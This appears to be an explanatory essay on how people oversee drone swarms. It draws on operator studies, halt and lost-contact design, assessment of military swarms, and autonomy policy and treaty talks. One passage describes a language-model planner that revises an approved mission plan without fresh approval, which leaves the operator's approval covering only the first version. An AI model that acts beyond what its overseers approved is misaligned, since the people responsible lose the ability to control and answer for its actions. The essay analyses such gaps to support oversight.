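Fan-out assumes that a robot does worse the longer the operator ignores it. But leaving a swarm alone can improve the result, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* describes it as the possible benefit of waiting after one command before giving another.

An operator who corrects a swarm too often can prolong the errors they are trying to fix, because the swarm needs time to settle after each order. Suppose the operator orders a squad to fly north, and faulty compasses put the drones up to 40 degrees off course. Every two seconds, each drone averages its direction with its neighbours', which halves the errors. After eight seconds, the largest error is 2.5 degrees. If each new order brings back the original errors, an operator who corrects the course every four seconds keeps the largest error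 from falling below 10 degrees.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues had 21 participants each guide 40 simulated robots around a square 100 metres across that contained 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so participants had reason to keep the swarm together. They could stop the robots, give them a direction, or switch on a rule that drew distant neighbours together and pushed close ones apart.

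Each participant did the task three times. In one run there was no delay. In another, each order took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture on the screen was 10 seconds old, so participants waited 20 seconds to see an order take effect. The remaining run had the same delays, but the display also predicted where each robot would be by the time participants could see a new order take effect.

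| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity (λ₂) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With a delay, people gave fewer orders and the swarm stayed better connected, which Walker and colleagues take as evidence of neglect benevolence, the idea that a swarm can benefit when its operator waits before giving orders. But the same people found fewer targets than they did without a delay, so the experiment is stronger evidence that waiting helps a swarm stay connected than that it helps the mission. It also can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of outdated information, because the operators who waited longer also had older information about the swarm.

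The prediction seems to have made up for much of the delay. The number of targets found with the prediction was not significantly different from the number found with no delay, although an experiment with 21 people could easily miss a small difference. The display assumed that each robot would keep its present speed and direction. The robots moved at half a metre a second, so the display had to predict at most 10 metres of movement. A flood-search drone covers 100 metres in 20 seconds and may turn a corner in that time.

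Participants also differed in how often they used the spacing rule. Frequent users kept the swarm together and covered more ground, but their robots followed the intended direction less accurately. Participants who rarely used the rule gave the robots more chance to agree on a direction. Both groups found about the same number of targets, so no single amount of interference was best.

Waiting to give a new order can also help when the old one happens to take the swarm somewhere useful. Suppose a drone flies towards its assigned place at 0.05 metres a second for every metre it still has to go. It has just left for a place 100 metres away when the operator decides that it should stop at 50 metres. If the operator changes the order at once, the drone starts at 2.5 metres a second, slows down as it gets closer and takes 78 seconds to come within a metre of its new place. Under the old order,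 it starts at 5 metres a second and passes the 50-metre point after 14 seconds, so giving the new order then saves more than a minute. If the operator waits 30 seconds, the drone has to fly back 28 metres, and the whole manoeuvre takes 96 seconds.

Each drone in a squad has its own best moment to receive an order, but the operator gives one order to all of them. The best time for the group is therefore a compromise, which is hard to judge from the screen. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) studied whether people could learn to find it. According to Kolling and colleagues, participants watched a scattered swarm move towards one formation and chose when to send it to a second, aiming to get it there as early as possible.

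People learned to get close to the best timing, and displays that showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on could improve their performance. This is encouraging for operators who have time to practise. But the researchers could calculate the best moment for comparison, so a person may not need to do the timing at all. In the flood search, software might hold an order for a few seconds and show the operator why. The operator would need a way to override it, because an order to keep clear of a helicopter can't wait for the robots to get into a tidier formation.

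### Trusting the swarm too much or too little

The swarm may have overlooked the unsearched street by the river, or a drone may already be on its way there. Suppose that sending another drone saves 180 seconds if the swarm has overlooked the street and wastes 60 seconds if it hasn't. Sending one is then worthwhile if the chance of an oversight is above 25 per cent. An operator who trusts the swarm too much will underestimate that chance and leave the street unsearched. Too little trust will lead the operator to keep pulling drones away from useful work.

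Verbruggen warns that people are prone to both errors, especially under pressure. Supervising is less tiring than steering, but it can be boring, and a bored operator's attention drifts. If something then goes wrong, the operator needs time to work out what the swarm is doing before taking over, and even a minute is a large part of a seven-minute search.

Showing people more of what the machine is doing is a partial remedy. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, cites earlier studies of automation in which more information raised people's trust but could also make them rely on the machine less. Both can be true because someone who understands a machine better may also know when to do without it. Walker also asked whether a good display could make people too trusting. This seems a real danger with summaries, since an ellipse representing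 a group of drones looks the same when one of them has a broken camera.

In 2017 Walker wrote that research on trust in swarms was only beginning, and most of the advice still comes from studies of other machines. A rescue service could measure the problem directly by planting errors in practice searches and recording how many the operator catches and how often the operator interferes when nothing is wrong.

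### One commander and 100 vehicles

The best evidence from real swarms comes from OFFSET, the DARPA programme in which Taranta and colleagues had one user control 174 vehicles. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the other main team at the programme's sixth and last field exercise, and answered "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The team's swarms had up to 55 aircraft and 30 ground vehicles at the third exercise, and up to 139 aircraft, 44 ground vehicles and 100 virtual vehicles at the sixth.

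The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. A typical mission began with a prepared plan. The commander then added orders, such as to survey a building, and the software could choose suitable vehicles nearby. The team had tried live video at earlier exercises, but it was of little use outdoors because of poor images, limited bandwidth and lost connections.

To measure workload, Adams and colleagues recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. An algorithm combined these into an estimate every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3 per cent, were in the overload range and none were in the underload range.

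Some periods were harder than the average suggests. During the first 35 minutes of a demonstration for visitors, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5 per cent for the rest of the shift. When vehicles blocked one another, commanders usually waited for them to find their own way out. With visitors watching, this commander stepped in early to get the swarm moving and had to write many more orders.

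The longest overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was struggling to give orders to a swarm of only 30 virtual vehicles. Half an hour later, more than 100 virtual vehicles were carrying out orders, and the commander's workload stayed mostly in the normal range. So the number of vehicles seems to have mattered less than whether the system worked.

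Choosing vehicles one by one was also a burden, and one commander called it "not only tedious, but error prone". At one point the software's automatic assignment was mixing real and virtual aircraft, and a commander had to pick out the virtual ones by hand, knowing that launching a real one could endanger the safety crew. The commander was right to distrust the software, but this brought back the work that the software was supposed to remove.

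On the last day, two commanders shared the swarm and divided the town between them. One reported a lower workload because a trusted colleague was looking after the other half. The other commander felt busier because they had to explain actions that might conflict and work out who had caused what near the boundary. A second operator in the flood search might therefore reduce the workload less than expected unless the two halves of the town could be searched independently.

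The answer "Yes!" needs several qualifications. The only two commanders had both helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. After the visitors left, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in the rest of the shift, but they were not all active at once, and the swarm included 30 virtual vehicles. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger and prepared the vehicles. The vehicles' targets carried printed tags that cameras could read easily, which a person under a tree in a flood would not have.

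The workload figures are also less reliable than their large number suggests. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload with an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. On some shifts they did the same for speech, and the noise meter failed much of the time. The algorithm also tended to misclassify stress as physical effort. A moderate workload also doesn't show that the commander noticed everything that mattered. The study does support the narrower claim that a highly trained commander with a support crew can direct about 100 real and virtual vehicles when the software assigns most of the work.

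### Stopping the swarm

On the day of the longest overload, the team launched in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, and some of the older aircraft began falling almost immediately. The commander's display was not receiving the vehicles' positions, and he or she couldn't send orders until that was fixed. The recall began about six minutes after the launch, by which time most of the flood search would be over.

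Even with a working display, sending a halt order once isn't enough. If each of the 40 drones has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a message, a single broadcast reaches all of them only 1.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁴⁰). Sending it three times raises the figure to 96 per cent, and five times to 99.96 per cent. These figures don't hold when the misses share a cause, as with a drone behind a hill, which will miss all five broadcasts.

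Relaying messages from drone to drone can help when a hill blocks the signal. Adams and colleagues' vehicles communicated through a base station and sometimes lost their connection because they needed a clear line of sight to it. Taranta and colleagues' swarm used a mesh network, in which vehicles can pass on messages for one another. They point out that with a base station, even two neighbouring drones can lose contact with each other if either one loses its connection, which makes a collision more likely.

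A swarm's ability to repair itself can also undermine a halt order. If 30 of the 40 drones receive the order and land, the other ten may treat them as failed, bid for the unsearched strips and spread out over the whole town. Designers can prevent this by having each drone repeat a halt order to its neighbours and announce, when it lands, that it stopped on purpose. The operator's screen should also list the drones that haven't confirmed the halt, because sending the order doesn't guarantee that all 40 have stopped.

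Designers can make drones stop even when no message can reach them by letting each one continue only while it keeps receiving a signal. Suppose the operator's station sends the signal every second and each drone misses 10 per cent of the signals. If a drone stops after three misses in a row, it has about a 30 per cent chance of stopping needlessly during a 400-second search, so a swarm of 40 would lose about 12 drones. If it stops after six, the chance that even one of the 40 stops needlessly is only about 1.4 per cent. However, a drone can then fly 30 metres after the last signal it receives. Designers would have to measure how long real interruptions last, because a tall building can block many signals in a row.

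The command "stop" also needs a definition. A drone that hovers will eventually run out of battery, and one that lands where it is may end up in the water. Sending all 40 home avoids both problems but creates a queue. If one drone can land every 15 seconds, the last needs enough battery for a ten-minute wait. In the OFFSET trials, the commander could order a vehicle to stop where it was or return to the launch area. Both commands would be useful in the flood search. The commander might stop the drones where they are if a helicopter is overhead, and send them back if the wind is rising.

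### When contact is lost

Losing contact can also leave the operator with outdated positions without the operator noticing. One OFFSET commander recalled "flying blind" when the team went on assigning vehicles while position reports were at least half a minute behind. A flood-search drone can travel 150 metres in that time, so the operator might send it to a street that it has already left. A growing circle around each drone's last known position would be better than a dot on the map, which implies that the position is current.

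The professionals Clark and colleagues consulted wanted the operator to set instructions in advance for drones that lose their connection. One suggestion was for the drones to carry out their last instruction and then patrol the area until the connection returns. This suits a search, since a drone that finishes its strip out of contact may still find someone and report it later. But a drone can also continue with a task the operator has cancelled. Clark and colleagues leave open which fallback works best.

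A time limit would reduce that risk. Suppose every drone starts to descend after 60 seconds without a signal and needs another 30 seconds to land. When the operator orders a halt and switches off the signal, every drone whose timer works should be down within 90 seconds, whether or not it received the order. The rescue service would lose a few drones in the water and leave some strips unfinished, but it could tell the helicopter pilot how long to wait.

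## Judging whether people control a fielded swarm

A rescue service that owns a swarm can read its logs and question the people who programmed it. Someone judging a military swarm from outside may have only a press release and a video. Both can follow the same procedure, but the outsider will have to leave more questions unanswered.

An assessor can start with something the swarm did that nobody can undo. Suppose each of the 40 drones in the flood search carries one life raft. A drone mistakes a floating tree for a person, drops its raft, and has nothing left for the swimmer it finds a minute later. The assessor traces the mistaken drop back through the three layers and asks, for each layer, who made the decision, when, with what information, and whether anyone could change it during the search.

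| Layer | Who decided | When | What they knew | Could it change during the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The operator, who allowed drops anywhere inside the boundary | Two minutes before launch | The street map, but not where debris was floating | Yes, for drones in radio contact |
| Control architecture | The maker's engineers, who let a drone drop its raft without asking its squad leader | A year earlier | The results of tests in clear water | No |
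| Coordination method | A programmer, who made the nearest drone respond to each sighting | Two years earlier | Nothing about this town | No, though the operator could recall a drone |

People made all three decisions, but only the operator could change anything during the search, and the operator didn't know about the debris. An assessor who reported only that the swarm was "under human control" would leave out the most useful finding.

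People well beyond the operator may have made the decisions that determine what a swarm does. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that a swarm operates at the lowest level of command, while the decision to use it may come from much higher up. They also describe how a targeteer, a specialist who analyses and proposes targets, narrows the commander's choice by proposing one target and leaving out others. In the flood search, an analyst might mark a hospital as evacuated. The operator would then have good reason to leave it outside the boundary, and if the analyst was wrong, nothing on the operator's screen would show the error.

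A few seconds sometimes determine whether an operator can change a decision during use. Suppose a drone announces each raft drop five seconds in advance so the operator can cancel it. The operator needs three seconds to notice the alert and two to judge the picture and press the button, and the signal takes one second to arrive. The cancellation comes a second too late. A 15-second warning would leave nine seconds to spare, unless several alerts came at once, but if there really were a swimmer, the raft would arrive ten seconds later.

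### Evidence worth asking for

| Question | Evidence that would help | Claim that wouldn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Signed orders, and a record of who changed the software | "There is a human in the loop" |
| When? | Time-stamped logs of proposals, approvals and actions | "The operator can step in at any time" |
| With what information? | A recording of the operator's screen, with the age of each position report | An edited video of the mission |
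| Could it change? | A trial in which the operator cancels orders halfway, over a poor radio link | A photograph of a stop button |

As with drone light shows, a video reveals little about how the drones coordinate or who chose their paths.

The number of drones per operator is also easy to misread. In *One pilot, five bombers*, Mukhina (2026) reports that one operator in Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, runs five bomber drones. In *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen*, Mukhina (2026) describes an app that lets one operator assign targets to drone crews. That operator might direct far more than five drones, but each drone still has its own human crew. A large staff isn't proof of control either. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite an estimate that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people, most of whom presumably have no say in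 what it does.

Approval logs are better evidence if the assessor checks the times. An operator who approved 40 raft drops in 80 seconds spent an average of two seconds on each and can't have examined the pictures closely. A log with no refusals is ambiguous, because the software may have been right every time or the operator may have stopped checking. Planting errors in a practice search would help to show which is true. If the operator catches all 20 planted errors, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than about 14 per cent of similar errors under the same workload.

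### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The US military wants software that lets one person direct vehicles from many makers. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one trained operator must currently direct each uncrewed vehicle constantly in all but the most basic tasks. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator would translate a commander's intent into instructions for a group of vehicles, and the person giving the orders would in theory need no special training.

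The Pentagon launched the project on 13 January 2026 as a prize challenge worth up to $100 million, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Operators would give orders by voice, text or touch. Companies work in sprints and must complete each one to enter the next. The Defense Innovation Unit runs the challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Defense One (2026) calls the group essentially a rebranding of Replicator, a programme that aimed to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly but missed a key August goal.

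The latest official news came on 19 November. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had advanced the programme and would publish the results when the challenge is complete. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* had described a six-month competition, but ten months after the launch the public knows the project's aims and has no results from which to judge its performance.

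One of those aims is that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why", as Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, put it. An assessor could test this by pausing an exercise at random moments, hiding the screen and asking the operator what each group of vehicles is doing and why. The assessor could then score the answers against the log.

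Donovan also wants the military to act faster, and at some point the two aims conflict. An operator who needs ten seconds to understand a change of plan can follow at most six changes a minute. If the software makes 20 changes a minute, the operator will be unable to follow at least 14 of them, unless the software groups the changes into something a person can understand.

It is less clear whether the orchestrator will assign a task to every vehicle or give goals to groups that share out the tasks themselves. Uncrewed Systems' trade magazine article *Swarm control* describes one company's product that takes the first approach. In this centralised architecture, a language model called Fury writes a mission plan, submits it for approval, and then gives each vehicle its task.

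But the software adjusts the plan as the situation changes, and if it does so without new approval, the operator has approved only the first version. In the flood search, the operator might approve a plan that sends ten drones to the riverside, and three minutes later the software might move them to the hospital. The log would contain an approved plan, although no person had approved the move. An assessor should ask which changes require new approval and who made that rule.

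The same product leaves each vehicle's own flight controls and autonomy software as they were, so part of the coordination remains with the vehicle makers. Told to hold, ten drones from one maker might hover while ten from another land in the water. The orchestrator's developer can't answer for both, and the assessor has to question every maker. There is at least a single office to start with. In July 2026 the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put swarming software under one manager, along with most other uncrewed systems. (Department of War is a secondary name that the Department of Defense has used since September 2025.)

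### Swarm software in Ukraine

In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote that robotic swarms were "not yet operational" and the technology "rather brittle". In Ukraine, single operators now regularly control groups of drones, but it is harder to establish how many of these groups are swarms. Artem Veselov (2026), in *Drone Swarms: Where Tactics End and Strategy Begins*, counts "swarm" among the most overused words of the war, because people routinely apply it to any large attack by Russian Shahed drones.

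The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes software for drones that deliver cargo at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, the software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group, and the drones fly there without satellite positioning. The operator can switch between drones with one click and flies each one by hand in the final minutes. The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

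The command layer is fairly clear here, because a person chooses the destination and controls the end of every flight. That manual control also limits the size of the group. If each drone needs two minutes of manual flying and five arrive together, the last has to wait eight minutes. The drones take off one after another, which would reduce the wait if the gaps were long enough. The ministry doesn't mention drones adjusting to one another on the way. If the software fixes all the routes before take-off, the system is closer to a drone light show than to a swarm.

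Fink and Westlake (2026) make a stronger claim in *NATO Drones*, that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, which works out to about 110 a day. They describe drones that exchange information and divide tasks, while software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue, based on its location, payload and chances of survival. An operator confirms the target and makes the final decision on whether to engage.

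The drones, as described, meet UNIDIR's definition of a swarm. However, Fink and Westlake acknowledge that they develop such systems, and they ask the reader to picture the scene rather than reporting a particular mission. They also don't say in how many of the 100,000 missions several drones divided tasks, so the total doesn't show how often, if ever, swarms were used.

Fink and Westlake also write that the drones can keep dividing tasks when communications are disrupted. An assessor would want to know how the operator makes the final decision during a disruption. The operator might have confirmed the target before losing contact, or the drone might wait, turn back or carry on. Fink and Westlake warn that once communications start to fail, there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence, and that autonomy can speed up the consequences of relying on it.

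*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a more modest picture. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone still takes three to six people. The analysis says nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, although Russia has come closest with its V2U. It later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim. TechRadar also described true military swarming as largely unproven in combat.

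| | Ukrainian cargo software | Swarmer, as its developers describe it | Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Operator marks an area | Operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage | Operator states intent by voice, text or touch |
| Control architecture | Software plans every route | Software helps choose the drone for the next task | Software tasks a mixed fleet, with the division of work still unclear |
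| Coordination method | Routes that avoid collisions | Drones share information and divide tasks by an unspecified method | Unspecified |
| Change during use | Operator can take over a drone | Unclear once contact is lost | Unclear until the results come out |

So the statement from 2020 is probably out of date, at least for small groups that divide up tasks. But the public accounts don't show how often operators refuse a target, which version of the software flew on a given day, or what limits a commander had set. Armed forces have good reasons to keep such records from an enemy, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a person makes the final decision.

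Investigators occasionally find evidence in the machine itself. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted object-recognition software in a drone's wreckage. Code like this can show what a drone was looking for, but not who launched it, what they knew about the area or whether they could have called it back. For a swarm, investigators would also need to know what messages the drone had received from the other drones.

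### A human decision for each use of force

The chair's summary of a 2016 UN meeting warned that with swarms of autonomous weapons it would be unclear how people could maintain "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate and argued in 2013 that people must have such control over individual attacks. On a strict reading, a person must decide on each use of force, knowing the target and the circumstances at the time.

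Requiring human approval is attractive for the life rafts because a person looking at the picture might notice that a drone has mistaken a tree for a swimmer. Suppose the drones propose 40 drops in 400 seconds, one every ten seconds, and 5 per cent of the proposals are wrong. An operator who takes 15 seconds over each can check only 26 in that time. If the operator had enough time to check them all and caught four errors out of five, the swarm would waste an average of 0.4 rafts per search, compared with 1.6 if the operator hurried and caught only one in five. Requiring human approval therefore achieves little unless the rate of proposals is also limited.

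Supporters of the strict position can accept that limit, since they want machines to use force no faster than people can judge it. Many of them also believe it is wrong for a machine to kill someone unless a person has decided on that death, even if machines make fewer mistakes.

Ekelhof argues that focusing only on the final decision is too narrow. Different people exercise different kinds of control at different points, through design, planning, intelligence and the limits placed on an operation. A person who approves a target in the last few seconds depends on all this earlier work and may be unable to correct it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote Neta Crawford's observation that although individuals pull the triggers, the causes of many unintended deaths may lie with the organisation.

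Limits set in advance can also contain the damage from a fault when the operator is distracted, which approval can't do. If the rescue service allows the swarm to drop at most ten rafts before the operator reviews the results, a fault in the recognition software can waste ten rafts but not 40.

The weakness in Ekelhof's argument is that it describes how armed forces work now, when there is usually a person near the end of the process who can notice that something has gone wrong. Without that person, the earlier decisions have to be good enough by themselves. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that relied on a map drawn by a human. On the strict view, nobody decided on that strike. On Ekelhof's view, the person who drew the map exercised some control, but how much depends on the size of the area and what else might have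 been in it.

Swarms make it difficult to say what counts as one decision. In an example from Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, a person chooses a target and authorises the swarm to attack it, and the drones determine which of them will carry out the attack. A human has decided on that use of force. If the person instead authorises attacks on anything of a certain type within a square kilometre, one human decision may lead to 40 attacks. The software that assigns the drones could be identical in both cases, so the assessor has to examine what the person authorised as well as the code.

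The two positions are partly compatible, because a commander can set limits in advance and still require a person to approve each irreversible act. The evidence about hurried operators is a good reason to add control at earlier stages, but a weaker reason to remove the final human decision, since giving operators more time would also solve the problem.

### Who answers for a mistake

Spreading control over many people seems to spread responsibility too. If the operator relied on the map, the analyst on an old report, and the programmer on tests in clear water, each can blame someone else when a raft goes to a tree and a swimmer drowns. The swimmer's family has no one to hold to account, though everyone may have acted reasonably.

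Defenders of distributed control reply that large organisations already divide decisions this way and can still hold people to account, as long as someone is responsible for each decision. The rescue service could make one person responsible for the drop rule, another for the map, and a third for accepting the whole system for use. Each would need the authority to refuse and enough information to know when they should. When Srinivasan and colleagues gave software agents a sepsis task, naming one safety lead likewise worked better than making every agent responsible.

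This reply works well for mistakes that someone could have foreseen. Emergent behaviour is harder, because the swarm may do something that none of the named people expected, even if they all did their jobs properly. The person who accepted the swarm for use can then answer for having accepted that risk, by explaining what the tests covered and why they thought that was enough. But it would often be unfair to punish them for the particular outcome, and a court might find nobody guilty.

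When a weapon kills someone, an organisation can owe the family an explanation and money even if no individual deserves punishment. Critics can fairly object that this isn't enough. An armed force that can't say in advance who would answer for a swarm's mistakes has a strong reason not to use it.

### Existing legal duties

Armed forces already have legal duties that cover swarms. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. They must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

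The duty to cancel makes it legally important whether people can change a decision while the swarm is in use. A force that launches a swarm it can't recall will find this duty harder to meet, so its planners need better reason to expect that the situation won't change. For example, a short flight over empty sea is easier to justify than an hour-long flight over a town.

Article 36 of the protocol, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

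For a swarm, the reviewers first have to decide what the weapon is. They may have approved the drone years ago, when one pilot flew one machine. New software that makes 40 drones divide up targets changes what they can do, even though the hardware is the same. A sensible review would cover the drones, the software and the maximum group size together, and reviewers would repeat it when any of them changes significantly. The article doesn't specify a method, and states rarely publish their reviews, so an outsider can usually ask whether one took place but not read it.

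The law on responsibility also fits swarms imperfectly. A state answers for what its armed forces do, whatever equipment they use. A commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but this rule doesn't cover what a drone does, because a drone can't commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to show that a person intended the unlawful result or, depending on the crime and the court, was reckless about it.

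### US policy on autonomy in weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department updated it in 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

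The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The order given to a swarm can therefore determine its category. A swarm sent against one identified vehicle looks semi-autonomous, even if the drones decide among themselves which of them will strike. The same swarm looks autonomous if it is sent to find and attack any vehicle of that type. An order to attack a group of vehicles falls between these cases, and the swarm's category then depends largely on how specific the group is.

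CSIS argues that the definition should explicitly include software that directs many drones, because people still tend to think of the weapon as the object that flies. This would suit swarms, in which there may be no single drone that makes the whole decision. But CSIS also says the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction, which is much broader than software that selects and engages targets. It could include a program that only plans routes, and reviewing such programs would leave senior officials little time for the cases that matter most.

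The policy is also under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. CSIS reports that the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the results and take corrective action. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the 2023 version lacks specific testing procedures for AI. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would keep the existing definitions and update them. Anyone assessing an American swarm should first check which version of the directive was in force when officials approved the swarm.

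### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Many governments want international rules that go further. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or restricts particular types of weapon. The convention has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

At its Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, members gave the convention's expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, Jurist reports. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

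Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the campaigner Beatrice Fihn, who called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The experts now have a text to write and a date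 to finish it, but a country that opposed binding rules in 2026 can block them again in 2028.

Earlier texts from the expert group give some idea of how an instrument might treat swarms. A working draft from 2024 described an autonomous weapon as a combination of one or more weapons and technological components that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The phrase "one or more" leaves room for a swarm. In 2023 the group had agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. A commander can put these limits in an order, so they belong to the command layer. They do not cover how the units divide up the work or adjust to one another. The drafting in 2027 and 2028 could change any of this.

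A limit on scale would be especially useful for swarms, but whether a swarm keeps to it can depend on the other two layers. In the flood search, a limit of one raft per drone still allows 40 drops. A limit of ten for the whole swarm requires the drones to share a count. If a hill splits the swarm into two groups that can't communicate, each group may drop ten rafts while its own count stays within the limit. The designers could prevent this by choosing, before launch, ten drones that may drop one raft each. The swarm could then drop no more than ten, but a drone without permission might be the only one to find a swimmer.
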